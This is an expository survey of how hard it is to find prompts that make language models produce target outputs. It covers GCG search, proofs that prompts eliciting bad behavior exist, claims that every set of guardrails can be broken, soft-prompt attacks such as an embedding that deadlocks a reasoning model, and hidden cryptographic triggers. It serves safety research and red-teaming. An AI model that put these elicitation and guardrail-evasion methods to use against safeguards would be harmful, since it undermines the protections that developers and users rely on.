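# Eliciting prompts for language models: whether they exist and what it costs to find them

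## The difference between a prompt existing and being findable

A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. The text it is given to continue is called a prompt, and the output depends heavily on it. An *eliciting prompt* is one that makes a given model produce a specified output or behavior, such as a particular sentence, a reply in verse, or a false answer to a factual question. The claim that at least one eliciting prompt exists includes no method for finding one. The *search effort*, meaning the computation, queries or working hours needed to find one, can range from a few seconds to more than anyone could ever carry out.

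### From a prompt to an output

Before a model processes a text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are common words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. The model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all its tokens, typically tens of thousands. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and does all further computation on these vectors. A token prompt consists only of tokens from the vocabulary. A soft prompt consists of arbitrary vectors that belong to no token, so a person cannot type one, but researchers with direct access to the model's computation can feed it in.

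One run of the network, called a forward pass, produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary. To write a longer text, the program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again, until it picks a special token that marks the end. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling, or always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt always gives the same output.

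The probability of a whole output y = (y₁, …, yₙ) after a prompt x is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If each of a string's twenty tokens has probability 0.9, the whole string has a probability of only about 0.12. Search methods usually work with the negative logarithm of the string's probability. This is called the *target loss*, because the target string is the exact text the search tries to produce, and it is lower when the string is more probable. If the string is fixed in advance, one forward pass over the prompt and string together is enough to compute every token's probability.

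### Three meanings of "elicit"

The strictest definition of a prompt existing requires an exact output under greedy decoding. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) state this definition in terms from control theory, calling an output "reachable" from a given starting text if adding some sequence of tokens makes the model produce it. They exclude the trivial case in which the added tokens spell out the output.

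A second definition requires only that the target string be probable enough. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, set a limit α on the loss, averaged over a set of queries and answers. For a single answer, this means a probability of at least e^(−α). The last step of the network gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain sampling every prompt has some chance of producing every finite string. The existence claim is therefore trivially true if the probability threshold is low enough. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) point out in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that a nonzero probability does not imply that greedy decoding ever produces the string.

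The two definitions can conflict in either direction. Suppose every token of a target is certain except one, which has probability 0.45 while a rival has 0.5. Sampling then produces the target nearly half the time, but greedy decoding never does. Now suppose the target has twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.4 and each more probable than its rivals. Greedy decoding produces this target every time, while sampling produces it about once in ninety million attempts. A target's probability guarantees that greedy decoding will produce it only if that probability is above one half. Each token's probability must then also be above one half, which makes it the most probable token in its place.

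Almost any long string is improbable, which makes a fixed probability threshold awkward. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the probability of a typical response of the same length and set the threshold at a chosen fraction of it.

Often the exact wording of a response doesn't matter. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, distinguish string elicitation, where the target is one exact response, from rubric elicitation, where a second model judges whether the response fits a description in ordinary language. Rubric elicitation accepts a large set of responses, so more prompts may succeed, but the judge determines which responses are in the set. The search also has no single target string whose loss it could lower, so Li and colleagues first look for a response that satisfies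 the rubric and then for a prompt that elicits it.

Researchers also often average judges' scores, which can hide whether any single prompt elicits the behavior. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a judge model that gives each response 1.0 for a strong match with the behavior, 0.5 for a partial match, 0.2 for a weak or ambiguous one and 0 for none. The elicitation score is the mean over all prompts. A mean of 0.2 over a hundred prompts could come from twenty strong matches and eighty failures, or from a hundred weak matches. The mean is a sensible measure of how widespread a behavior is, but not of whether any prompt brings it out.

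Whichever definition is used, a claim that a prompt exists must also specify which prompts are allowed. If they include requests to repeat a sentence word for word, it is easy to elicit that sentence from a model that follows instructions. Li and colleagues found that some of their trained searchers resorted to such requests. Limiting the prompt's length, or forbidding it from containing the target, can make the task difficult.

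### Checking, deciding, finding, proving absence

With a model, a definition of success and a set of permitted prompts in hand, there are four tasks that people easily run together:

1. Checking: does this one prompt elicit the target?
2. Deciding: does any prompt in the set elicit it?
3. Finding: produce a prompt that does.
4. Verification: prove that no prompt in the set does.

Checking a prompt takes only one forward pass when the target is a fixed string. It takes more compute when a judge has to read the response, because the model must first generate it token by token. Sampling can turn even the check of a single prompt into a search problem. Lin and colleagues consider a model that picks each token from its ten most probable candidates. One prompt can then have up to 10²⁰ different twenty-token responses, and the check has to determine whether any of them is both unwanted and probable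 enough. They also note that finding such a response proves that one exists, since anyone can examine it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The same is true of searches over prompts. Bhargava and colleagues treat the set of outputs their search reached as a lower bound on the reachable set.

A procedure that correctly decides whether some eliciting prompt of twenty tokens begins with any given tokens can also be used to find such a prompt, if one exists. One tries each vocabulary item in first place until the answer is yes, keeps that token, and repeats the process for each remaining place. For a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 640,000 questions. A proof of existence does not provide such a procedure, since it usually shows only that the whole set contains an eliciting prompt, without identifying which token comes first.

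Without a shortcut, a search has to check every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10⁹⁰, prompts of exactly twenty tokens (roughly one sentence). At one forward pass per prompt and a billion passes a second, checking them all would take about 10⁸¹ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

The figure rules out exhaustive search, the most obvious method of verification, but it does not show that a working prompt is hard to find. If one prompt in a million works, random guessing needs about a million checks on average, however large the set is. The difficulty depends on the fraction of prompts that work and on whether failed prompts help locate working ones. The target loss can help with this because it distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless prompt.

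### The hash function as a model case

Cryptography has the clearest example of things that certainly exist but that nobody can find. A cryptographic hash function turns a message of almost any length into a short digest of fixed length. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), a United States federal specification, defines one such function, SHA-256, which accepts messages of fewer than 2⁶⁴ bits and returns 256 bits. Computing a digest takes a tiny fraction of a second.

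There are 2⁵¹² messages of 512 bits but only 2²⁵⁶ digests, so at least one digest must belong to 2²⁵⁶ or more messages. Pairs of different messages with the same digest (collisions) therefore exist in enormous numbers. Yet NIST says it is computationally infeasible to find even one such pair, or to find a message that fits a given digest.

The same counting argument applies to prompts. Twenty-token prompts outnumber ten-token outputs by a factor of about 10⁴⁵, so under greedy decoding some ten-token output must have at least 10⁴⁵ prompts that produce it. As with digests, counting does not identify that output or guarantee that any particular output has a prompt.

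Rogaway (2007) observes in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that for any fixed hash function, a short, fast program that prints a collision certainly exists, because the colliding pair can be written into it. People do not know which program it is. Likewise, if an eliciting prompt exists for a particular model and target, so does a trivial program that prints it. A claim that no efficient method exists for finding the prompt must therefore be about either a whole family of problems, which one algorithm would have to solve without having the answers built in, or the methods people actually know. Those methods can improve, as they did for the older hash function MD5, which has always had collisions and for which an ordinary computer can now find one in seconds.

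### What complexity theory means by "hard"

Complexity theory studies families of problems. It counts an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP contains those in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. Deciding whether a token prompt exists fits this pattern if prompt length must stay in proportion to the task, a limit that Yu and colleagues impose. The prompt is the certificate, and running the model checks it. A "no" has no obvious certificate of this kind, so verifying that no prompt exists looks harder still.

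Yu and colleagues prove that finding a prompt with a given loss is NP-hard, by encoding logic puzzles as transformers (the network design behind most language models). A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no efficient algorithm for finding prompts succeeds on every model and target. This is *worst-case hardness*. The *typical difficulty*, or how much searching is needed for the models and targets that people meet in practice, could still be low.

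Cryptographers need problems that are hard on typical inputs, not only in the worst case. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Given the output for a randomly chosen input, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but whether P ≠ NP implies that they exist is an open problem. SHA-256 is used in practice as a one-way function, and its designers worked to make it hard to invert. Developers of ordinary language models don't try to make prompts hard to find, so it would be rash to assume that finding one is as hard as inverting a hash function. However, someone who plants a secret trigger in a model can deliberately use cryptography to make the trigger hard to find.

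### Access and the price of a search

The available search methods depend on the searcher's access to the model. With white-box access, the searcher has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the target loss would respond to a small change in each number of each embedding. Methods such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) use these gradients to choose which tokens to swap. With black-box access, the searcher can only send prompts and see the outputs. If the service returns probabilities with its text, the searcher can tell whether a new prompt came closer to the target, but with text alone, they may learn only that the prompt failed.

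Studies measure the effort of a search in different units. White-box studies usually count forward passes and gradient computations, and a gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, including its own forward pass. Black-box studies count queries, and people who write prompts by hand count hours. When a judge model decides what counts as success, its fees should be included too. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), producing 200 responses to test a behavior took an average of 210 seconds on one H200, a data-center graphics processor, and the judge model cost about $3.70 for each method compared. That is little for a test suite, but at the same pace, a search that needed a million responses would occupy the processor for about twelve days. A success rate, the share of targets for which a search finds an eliciting prompt, therefore means little without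 the search budget.

### Which question a safety claim answers

When a developer reports that testers spent a thousand hours without finding a prompt that elicits some dangerous behavior, that is evidence about how hard such a prompt is to find. Failed attempts can't verify that the model is incapable of the behavior unless they cover every permitted prompt. A theorem that an eliciting prompt exists refutes the claim that the model is incapable, but leaves open whether anyone will find the prompt before the model is obsolete.

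Jiang and Haghtalab argue that worst-case hardness gives no meaningful guarantee of safety, since an attacker needs to succeed on only some harmful instances. They take the many known ways around deployed safeguards as a sign that computation is rarely the obstacle in practice. That seems right for ordinary models, although it is inferred from searches that succeeded.

The definition of success also matters. Jiang and Haghtalab remark that anyone who must specify a harmful text in full before eliciting it already has the text, so existence claims about exact strings are of little use in judging whether a model would reveal information the attacker lacks. The same kind of claim is more worrying for a robot, because an attacker may already know what path a drone must fly to hit something and need only an input that makes it fly there.

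## Proofs that eliciting prompts exist, and limits on what prompts can reach

Some existence proofs show how to build the prompt, and some put an upper limit on its length. A length limit makes the set of candidates finite, though usually still far too large to search. Other proofs do neither. There are far fewer short prompts than long outputs, so short prompts cannot reach most long outputs. This is true of any language model, regardless of how it was trained.

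### Bringing out a rare component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text. Before any prompt, the model gives a text s the probability

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

Here P₋ is a source of badly behaved text, P₊ is a source of well-behaved text, and α is the bad source's share, which may be tiny. "Bad" refers to one behavior at a time, such as politeness. Every sentence has a score from −1 to +1 for that behavior, and sentences from P₋ must have an expected score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever text comes before them.

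A prompt changes the shares. By Bayes' rule, the bad source's share after a prompt s is

α · P₋(s) / (α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s))

If the prompt is far more probable under P₋ than under P₊, this share is close to 1 and the model continues almost exactly as P₋ would. Wolf and colleagues also assume that the two sources remain distinguishable: each further sentence drawn from P₋ adds more than a fixed amount β, on average, to the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s). After n sentences the average is above βn. At least one text must do as well as the average, so a prompt with a ratio above e^(βn) exists. It follows that a prompt of

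(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is enough to push the expected score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, for any positive ε.

The logarithm keeps this length small. Based on experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With ε = 0.1, the formula then gives two to seven sentences, even though only between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion of the unprompted model's texts come from the bad source. Making the behavior a thousand times rarer adds at most 1.4 sentences, and so does sampling a thousand responses and keeping the best-behaved one. Instructions to behave well, placed ahead of the prompt, add more, because the required length grows in proportion to the length of the instructions.

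The proof constructs the prompt by drawing it from P₋. If the logarithm of the ratio also doesn't vary too much, most long enough samples from P₋ work. With the values that Wolf and colleagues estimate for one behavior (β = 20 and a variance of 50 per sentence), a sample of more than five sentences succeeds at least 90% of the time. But nobody can draw from P₋ directly, and Wolf and colleagues concede that the component "is not accessible to us". A searcher could sample texts from the unprompted model and wait for one from P₋. This takes 1/α attempts on average, although the prompt's length grows only with ln(1/α). At one attempt per second, the search would take an average of about two years if α is one in 66 million and more than 300,000 years if it is one in ten trillion.

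In their own test, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat on disagreeable statements, sampled text from the copy and fed it to the original model. The original's answers turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences. This is a workable way to search for eliciting prompts, but it requires first building a model that already shows the behavior. That may be worthwhile for a tester who wants to know whether the original can be brought to do the same, but someone who only wants the text can take it from the copy.

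Wolf and colleagues also estimated β to be about five times smaller in the base model, before its training as a chat assistant. They conjecture that such training makes bad behavior rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out with a prompt.

The proof depends on the mixture assumption. Within their framework, Wolf and colleagues claim that eliciting prompts exist for any behavior that a model shows with nonzero probability. A model that ignores its prompt and writes a rude sentence one time in a thousand shows rudeness with nonzero probability, yet no prompt makes it more likely. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model has no component P₋, which would have to stay rude on average after every possible beginning. Giving every token a nonzero probability makes any finite rude text possible, but it doesn't guarantee that such a component exists. Real models do respond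 to their prompts, and Wolf and colleagues found that Llama's internal representations of good and bad statements form separate clusters, but they leave open whether real models split into components of the required kind.

### A transformer that runs its prompt as a program

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove a much stronger existence claim for a transformer designed to satisfy it. For every computable function (one that some computer program can compute), there is a prompt that makes this fixed transformer compute the function on any input.

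The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction moves the machine along a tape, writes a digit, jumps to another instruction if the current cell holds a given digit, or halts the machine. A vocabulary of 23 tokens is enough to write every such program and its input. The transformer generates a log of the program's run, and at each step it works out from the log which instruction comes next and what the tapes contain. When the program halts, the transformer writes the answer between two marker tokens. A computation of t steps on a standard Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, requires at most on the order of t · log t generated tokens.

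With this construction, anyone who has a program for the function can translate it mechanically into a prompt. The translation uses 27 instructions for each state of a two-tape Turing machine, plus one to halt. A jump takes one token for every instruction it skips, so the prompt's length grows no faster than the square of the number of states.

The result is less useful than it looks for eliciting a known target string, though, because the obvious program writes the target out digit by digit, so the prompt already contains the answer. The transformer also produces its log before the answer, so a separate step has to extract the target. No algorithm can always find the shortest prompt for a given output, for the same reason that none can always find the shortest program that prints a given string. Even checking one prompt may never finish, because some programs run forever and no algorithm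 can recognize all of them in advance.

Qiu and colleagues set their transformer's weights by hand. It uses "hardmax" attention, an idealization in which each step draws only on the best-matching earlier tokens. The main theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, although they show that the number of bits needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the input and the computation. For the result to apply to a model trained on ordinary text, that model would have to follow long programs without error, and the proof gives no reason to think that any trained model does.

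### The claim that every set of guardrails has a hole

NIST (2026), the United States standards agency, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Vassilev concludes that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails include the training, filters and rules that developers use to keep a system from producing prohibited content. NIST adds that the proof gives attackers no method for finding new exploits. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* also does not report a method for finding such a prompt or a limit on its length.

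The underlying paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), starts from Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. Roughly, for any checker that never accepts a false statement, there is a true statement it cannot confirm. Vassilev tries to extend this result to prompts and guardrails.

When a guardrail can't prove every truth about which prompts are harmful, whether an attack can succeed depends on how it treats the prompts it can't decide. If it admits only prompts it can prove harmless, incompleteness makes it reject some harmless prompts but doesn't let harmful ones through. A guardrail that blocks only prompts it can prove harmful will let some harmful prompts through. Even then, a prompt that gets past the guardrail elicits the behavior only if the model can produce it.

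NIST's wording also makes the claim too broad. A system that answers every request with the same refusal has a finite guardrail that no prompt defeats, and so does a system that can return only a hundred approved replies. The claim needs to be limited to systems that remain useful for an open-ended range of requests.

Even then, Gödel's theorem fits deployed systems awkwardly, because it concerns infinitely many statements, whereas a deployed model accepts only prompts up to some maximum length. Suppose the model uses greedy decoding, its responses also have a maximum length, and a fixed rule determines which responses are prohibited. Then the prompts that elicit a prohibited response form a finite list, and a perfect guardrail exists that blocks exactly those prompts. Nobody could compile the list, for much the same reason that nobody can find two messages with the same SHA-256 digest, so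 a perfect guardrail, like an eliciting prompt, can exist and still be infeasible to find.

The weaker claim that we should expect gaps in any practical guardrail is easier to defend, and it doesn't depend on the argument from Gödel. Help Net Security reports that when the input is human language, a finite set of rules leaves compliance ambiguous and an adversary has limitless ways to disguise a harmful request. Vassilev's stated goal is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have, but the theorem doesn't address search effort.

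### Counting prompts against outputs

Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces exactly one output, so a set of prompts cannot reach more outputs than it has members. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 32,000²⁰ prompts of up to 20 tokens and 32,000²⁵ possible outputs of 25 tokens. The prompts can therefore reach at most about one in 32,000⁵ of these outputs, which is fewer than one in 10²². This limit applies however good the model is, and adding a fixed request before or after every prompt does not change it, because each combination still produces only one output.

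The same argument applies when outputs are sampled, though the figure changes. The probabilities of all outputs after a given prompt add up to at most 1, so at most 100 outputs can have a probability of 1% or more. With that threshold, prompts of up to 20 tokens reach fewer than one in 10²⁰ of the 25-token outputs. The bound excludes nothing once the threshold falls to about 3 × 10⁻²³, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about one eighth per token. That is not unusual for ordinary text.

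Yu and colleagues turn this count into a general theorem. If the permitted prompt length grows more slowly than the output length, then beyond a certain output length every transformer has targets that no permitted prompt can elicit with a loss of α or less. That output length does not depend on the transformer's weights. They also prove a related result for prompts limited to a fixed fraction of the output's length. For a fraction of four fifths and a probability threshold of 1%, their formula guarantees an unreachable target at every output length above 23 tokens. The formula is cautious, since a direct count gives the same conclusion from three tokens upward.

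How much this matters depends on which outputs people want. Nearly all sequences of 25 tokens are gibberish. Suppose that about 100 tokens would make sense at each point in a text, a made-up but reasonable number. That gives 10⁵⁰ sensible outputs of 25 tokens. There are about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, so counting alone doesn't rule out a prompt for every sensible output. If prompts are limited to ten tokens, though, they can reach fewer than one in 88,000 of the sensible outputs.

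Someone who picks a random string of 25 tokens and searches for a prompt of at most 20 tokens that produces it will almost certainly fail, and more computation won't help. The counting argument doesn't show which strings are unreachable. It also doesn't apply to soft prompts, which are unlimited in number and are the subject of Jiang and Haghtalab's surjectivity theorem.

### One prompt for many queries

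People often want one prompt to work with many queries, such as an instruction placed before every question. Yu and colleagues show that a transformer can be designed to make this possible. Given N queries, none of which is the beginning of another, and a maximum answer length, a transformer exists that has a suitable prompt for every possible set of answers. The prompt may be more than N times as long as the longest answer, which is long enough to contain all the answers.

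The guarantee fails without a maximum answer length. Yu and colleagues' incompleteness theorem covers prompts of length at most c · Lᵈ, where L is the length of the longest answer and c and d are fixed. For some sets of queries and some limit on the loss, no transformer has such a prompt for every set of answers.

Their proof uses two queries with different correct answers. Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, takes a weighted average over the input. When the prompt is very long, a short query contributes little to that average, so the model gives nearly the same output probabilities after either query and cannot give a high probability to both correct answers. Yu and colleagues calculate the resulting loss when the queries have the same length and last token and the answers are longer than the queries. A long enough prompt then leaves an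 average loss of at least about ln 2, so the correct answers have a probability of at most about one half, again as a geometric mean.

Prompts much shorter than the answer have a different weakness. They may strongly affect the first few words, but their influence fades as the answer continues, and the average loss per token ends up almost the same as without a prompt. For each transformer, both effects set in beyond some length. The theorems do not give a number for this length, and it could be longer than any text the model accepts.

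The incompleteness theorem does not contradict Qiu and colleagues' result. Yu and colleagues point out that the transformer in that result is specially constructed. Its hardmax attention can also pick out a single token from a prompt of any length, which ordinary attention with fixed weights cannot do. The theorem also does not restrict a search for one target after one fixed request, because its proof needs two queries with different answers.

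### A measured reachable set

Bhargava and colleagues tested how many single-token outputs short prompts can reach in Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took snippets of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the snippet, made a chosen token the model's most probable continuation. They first searched for prompts of one to three tokens with a greedy method that builds the prompt backward from the target, then used GCG for prompts of four, six, eight and ten tokens.

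| Target token | Share reached with at most ten prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that actually came next (5,000 snippets) | over 97% in all three models |
| One of the model's 75 most probable tokens (25 snippets) | at least 85% in all three models; 89.39% in Falcon-7b |
| A token drawn evenly from the most to the least probable | 46.43% in Falcon-7b |

The first result is the least surprising, since the true next token is often already likely under the model. The last is more informative because it shows that, among the tokens the search reached, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to how long the prompt had to be. Some of the least probable tokens became the most probable with four or fewer prompt tokens. A token's low probability under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that no prompt can elicit it.

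The search failed for more than half of the targets sampled uniformly, but not because there were too few possible prompts. Bhargava and colleagues give Falcon's vocabulary as 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts for only 65,536 possible outputs. Either the model's weights make the missed outputs unreachable, or the search failed to find prompts that exist.

Bhargava and colleagues prove one limit that applies to specific outputs, but only for a single attention layer. With the snippet alone, the layer produces some output, part of which may point away from the desired one. A prompt of k tokens can't cancel that part if it is larger than k times a number computed from the snippet, the layer's weights and the maximum size of the prompt's embeddings. The limit loosens as the prompt gets longer. A full model stacks dozens of such layers with other computations between them,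 so the theorem doesn't show which of the tokens that the search missed are unreachable.

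## Arbitrary input vectors compared with real tokens

If a model has a vocabulary of V tokens and each embedding has d numbers, a prompt of n tokens is one of Vⁿ points in a space with n × d dimensions. A soft prompt can be any point in that space. For Pythia-70M, a small open model with V = 50,304 and d = 512, specifying one token takes about 15.6 bits. Specifying an arbitrary vector at 16 bits per number takes 8,192 bits, about 525 times as many.

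A point drawn at random from the space of input vectors has probability zero of being a token prompt. Soft prompts might still elicit nothing more than token prompts do, because a network could map all the extra points to outputs that token prompts already reach. Whether it does depends on how the network is built.

### Every output vector has an input

Jiang and Haghtalab prove that in most modern transformers the extra inputs are enough to reach every possible output vector, a property called surjectivity. A transformer is a stack of sublayers that alternate between attention and a small feed-forward network. Most current designs wrap each sublayer in the same way:

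g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

Here x is the input vector and f is the attention or feed-forward step. LN is layer normalization, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, rescales the result to a fixed length, and then multiplies each entry by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β. This arrangement is called pre-layer normalization because LN comes before f. The added x is the residual connection, which carries the input past f unchanged.

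The proof that g can produce any vector y has four steps:

1. However long x is, LN(x) is never longer than √d · ‖γ‖ + ‖β‖. Since f is continuous, its output over inputs of that size can't exceed some length M.
2. An input x produces y exactly when x = y − f(LN(x)). Call the right-hand side F(x).
3. F(x) is never longer than ‖y‖ + M, so F maps the ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself.
4. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. At that point x = F(x), so g(x) = y.

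Informally, f can add only a limited correction, while x can be anything, so the sum x + f(x) can reach any target. The same argument works for a whole sequence of n vectors. Chaining surjective sublayers gives a surjective network, so for any sequence of n output vectors, some sequence of n input vectors produces it.

Training can't remove this property, because the proof assumes only that f is continuous. For the same reason, the property is little evidence of what a model is good for. An untrained network has it, and Jiang and Haghtalab note that a function that returns its input unchanged does too. But the property does depend on the wrapping, as they show that attention alone and two-layer feed-forward networks alone can't produce some outputs for a substantial share of possible weights.

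To turn an output vector into a token, the model scores each token by multiplying the output vector with that token's own vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results. If a token's vector scores higher with itself than with any other token's vector, a long enough output vector in its direction makes the token almost certain. If no direction gives a token a higher score than every other token, greedy decoding can never choose it, even with arbitrary input vectors.

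Brouwer's theorem doesn't show how to find the input, but Jiang and Haghtalab found inputs for GPT-2, a model from 2019, by gradient descent. They optimized one input vector for each output token, working from left to right and keeping the earlier vectors fixed. They started each vector at zero and took 200 steps to reduce the squared distance between the model's output at that position and the desired output. Their targets were 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, up to 37 words long, and 25 strings of 2 to 50 random words. The method succeeded on all 45 and took about ten seconds per token on an A100 graphics processor.

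GPT-2 can't have seen the news sentences in training. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore warn against treating an elicited sentence as evidence that a model was trained on it, especially when the input is far from ordinary use.

### When the model reads its own output

In the GPT-2 demonstration, the search could adjust a new vector for every output token. In ordinary prompting, the searcher controls only the prompt, and the model generates each token from the prompt and its own earlier output. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems do not directly apply to ordinary prompting, and their Theorem B.3 shows that surjectivity fails in a simplified version of it.

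In that version, a prompt of n arbitrary vectors produces an output vector b₁. The model appends b₁ to its input and produces b₂. Each layer carries its input forward through the residual connection and adds a correction of limited size, so the whole network can move a vector by at most some distance C. Since b₂ starts out as b₁, no prompt can produce a pair of outputs more than C apart.

This removes the guarantee but doesn't show that any particular text is unreachable. A real language model picks a token and appends that token's embedding instead of b₁, so b₂ has to lie within C of the embedding. That may still allow any token in the vocabulary to come next.

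A robot's controller can avoid the limit even though it also reads back its own actions, because it receives a new observation at each step. The searcher can therefore again choose one vector freely for each output. For a controller of this design, Jiang and Haghtalab prove that almost any sequence of actions has a sequence of observations that produces it. However, those observations are arbitrary vectors, and a real camera might never produce them.

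### How much text one vector controls

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured the case that matters for prompting, where the vectors come first and the model writes the rest. He took a random context, chose a random string of t tokens as the target, and let an optimizer adjust the embeddings of the first a tokens of the context for 300 steps. A trial succeeded if greedy decoding then gave the whole target. For each a, he estimated the target length at which half the trials succeeded. This length grew in proportion to a:

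t_max = κ · a

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one input vector controls.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Output tokens per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
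| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

The last column divides the bits in one vector by the bits needed to specify κ tokens. Fort hypothesizes that control depends on the relative size of the input and output spaces. If so, this ratio should be about the same for every model. It stays between 15 and 25 for the Pythia models. Phi-1 fits less well, since its vectors are as long as those of Pythia-1.4B but control only a third as many tokens.

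Other results also support the idea that a vector has a fixed amount of control over the output. The number of tokens it could control fell to about a quarter when the optimizer could change only a quarter of the vector's numbers, and also when one vector had to work in four contexts at once. The distance between the vector and the target mattered less. In Pythia-70M, placing up to 100 unrelated tokens between them made no visible difference, and with 2,000 in between, one vector still controlled about eight target tokens.

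Fort also ran a token search on Pythia-70M. It replaced tokens at the start of a 40-token context one by one, trying the whole vocabulary at each position and keeping the token that made the target most probable. To succeed half the time, it had to replace about 12 tokens for a one-token target, 17 for two tokens and 33 for four. One vector therefore controls as much output as roughly 200 to 280 tokens do under this search.

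Almost all of that advantage comes from the amount of information a vector holds. The token search used 8 to 12 bits of input for each bit of output, while the vectors used about 22, so tokens were more efficient. The model may not use all 16 bits of each number in a vector, which would narrow the difference.

The token figures also depend on the search. Fort's search needed far more prompt tokens than the minimum set by a counting argument, which is about one per random target token. It visited each position once and never revised an earlier choice, so shorter prompts may well exist.

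### Why rounding to the nearest token fails

Finding a soft prompt by gradient descent is comparatively easy, but replacing each of its vectors with the nearest token embedding usually fails to produce a working prompt. This rounding moves every vector in the region closest to a token onto that token's embedding, even if the vector is far from it. Gradient descent can end up far from any token embedding because the target loss doesn't penalize that distance.

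*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesizes that for any text of a given length, there is a soft prompt that rounds to that text and performs a task almost as well as the best soft prompt. A soft prompt for sorting film reviews could then round to a recipe, or to an instruction to do the opposite. If the hypothesis holds, a reader cannot tell from the nearest tokens what a soft prompt does.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the failure in detail. They trained a single vector to make words such as "Wait" likely after each step of a model's reasoning, so that the model keeps reasoning without finishing its answer. Rounding the vector to the nearest token generally returned the loss to its level before training.

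They then trained two such vectors independently and tested points on the straight line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so small changes to either vector did little harm. After rounding, the loss was high along the entire line, including at the ends. Rounding every 300 steps during training didn't help either. The loss recovered after each rounding but jumped at the next, and the jumps didn't shrink. Other ways of measuring distance gave no better result.

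Zhang and colleagues conclude that rounding moves the vector too far for it to keep working, but their noise experiment suggests that distance isn't the whole explanation. Training still worked when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the vector. The entries of the model's own embeddings have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the noise was roughly ten times as large as a typical token embedding, and rounding still ruined the result. This is likely because random noise in a space with thousands of dimensions mostly misses the few directions that matter, whereas rounding removes what distinguishes the trained vector from every token. Training under noise may also have made the vector longer, which would put it farther from all tokens.

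A token prompt can exist even when rounding trained vectors to real tokens fails. In the ETH Zurich bachelor's thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) trained 20 vectors that make the model answer in German when placed after an English request. They worked for 97% of 30 requests in Gemma-2-2B and 93% in Qwen3-1.7B, two small open models. After rounding, they produced no German answers. A search with the same objective that tested real tokens throughout found 20-token suffixes that worked for 53% of the requests in Gemma and 80% in Qwen. A person can also write such a prompt by asking for an answer in German.

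### Whether prompts can reproduce steering

Researchers can also steer a model by adding vectors to its activations, which are the vectors it computes between its layers. This technique is called activation steering. To make a model answer in German, for example, they average its activations on German texts and on English texts, subtract the English average from the German one, and add the difference to the activations while the model writes. Steering may bring out a behavior that no prompt would.

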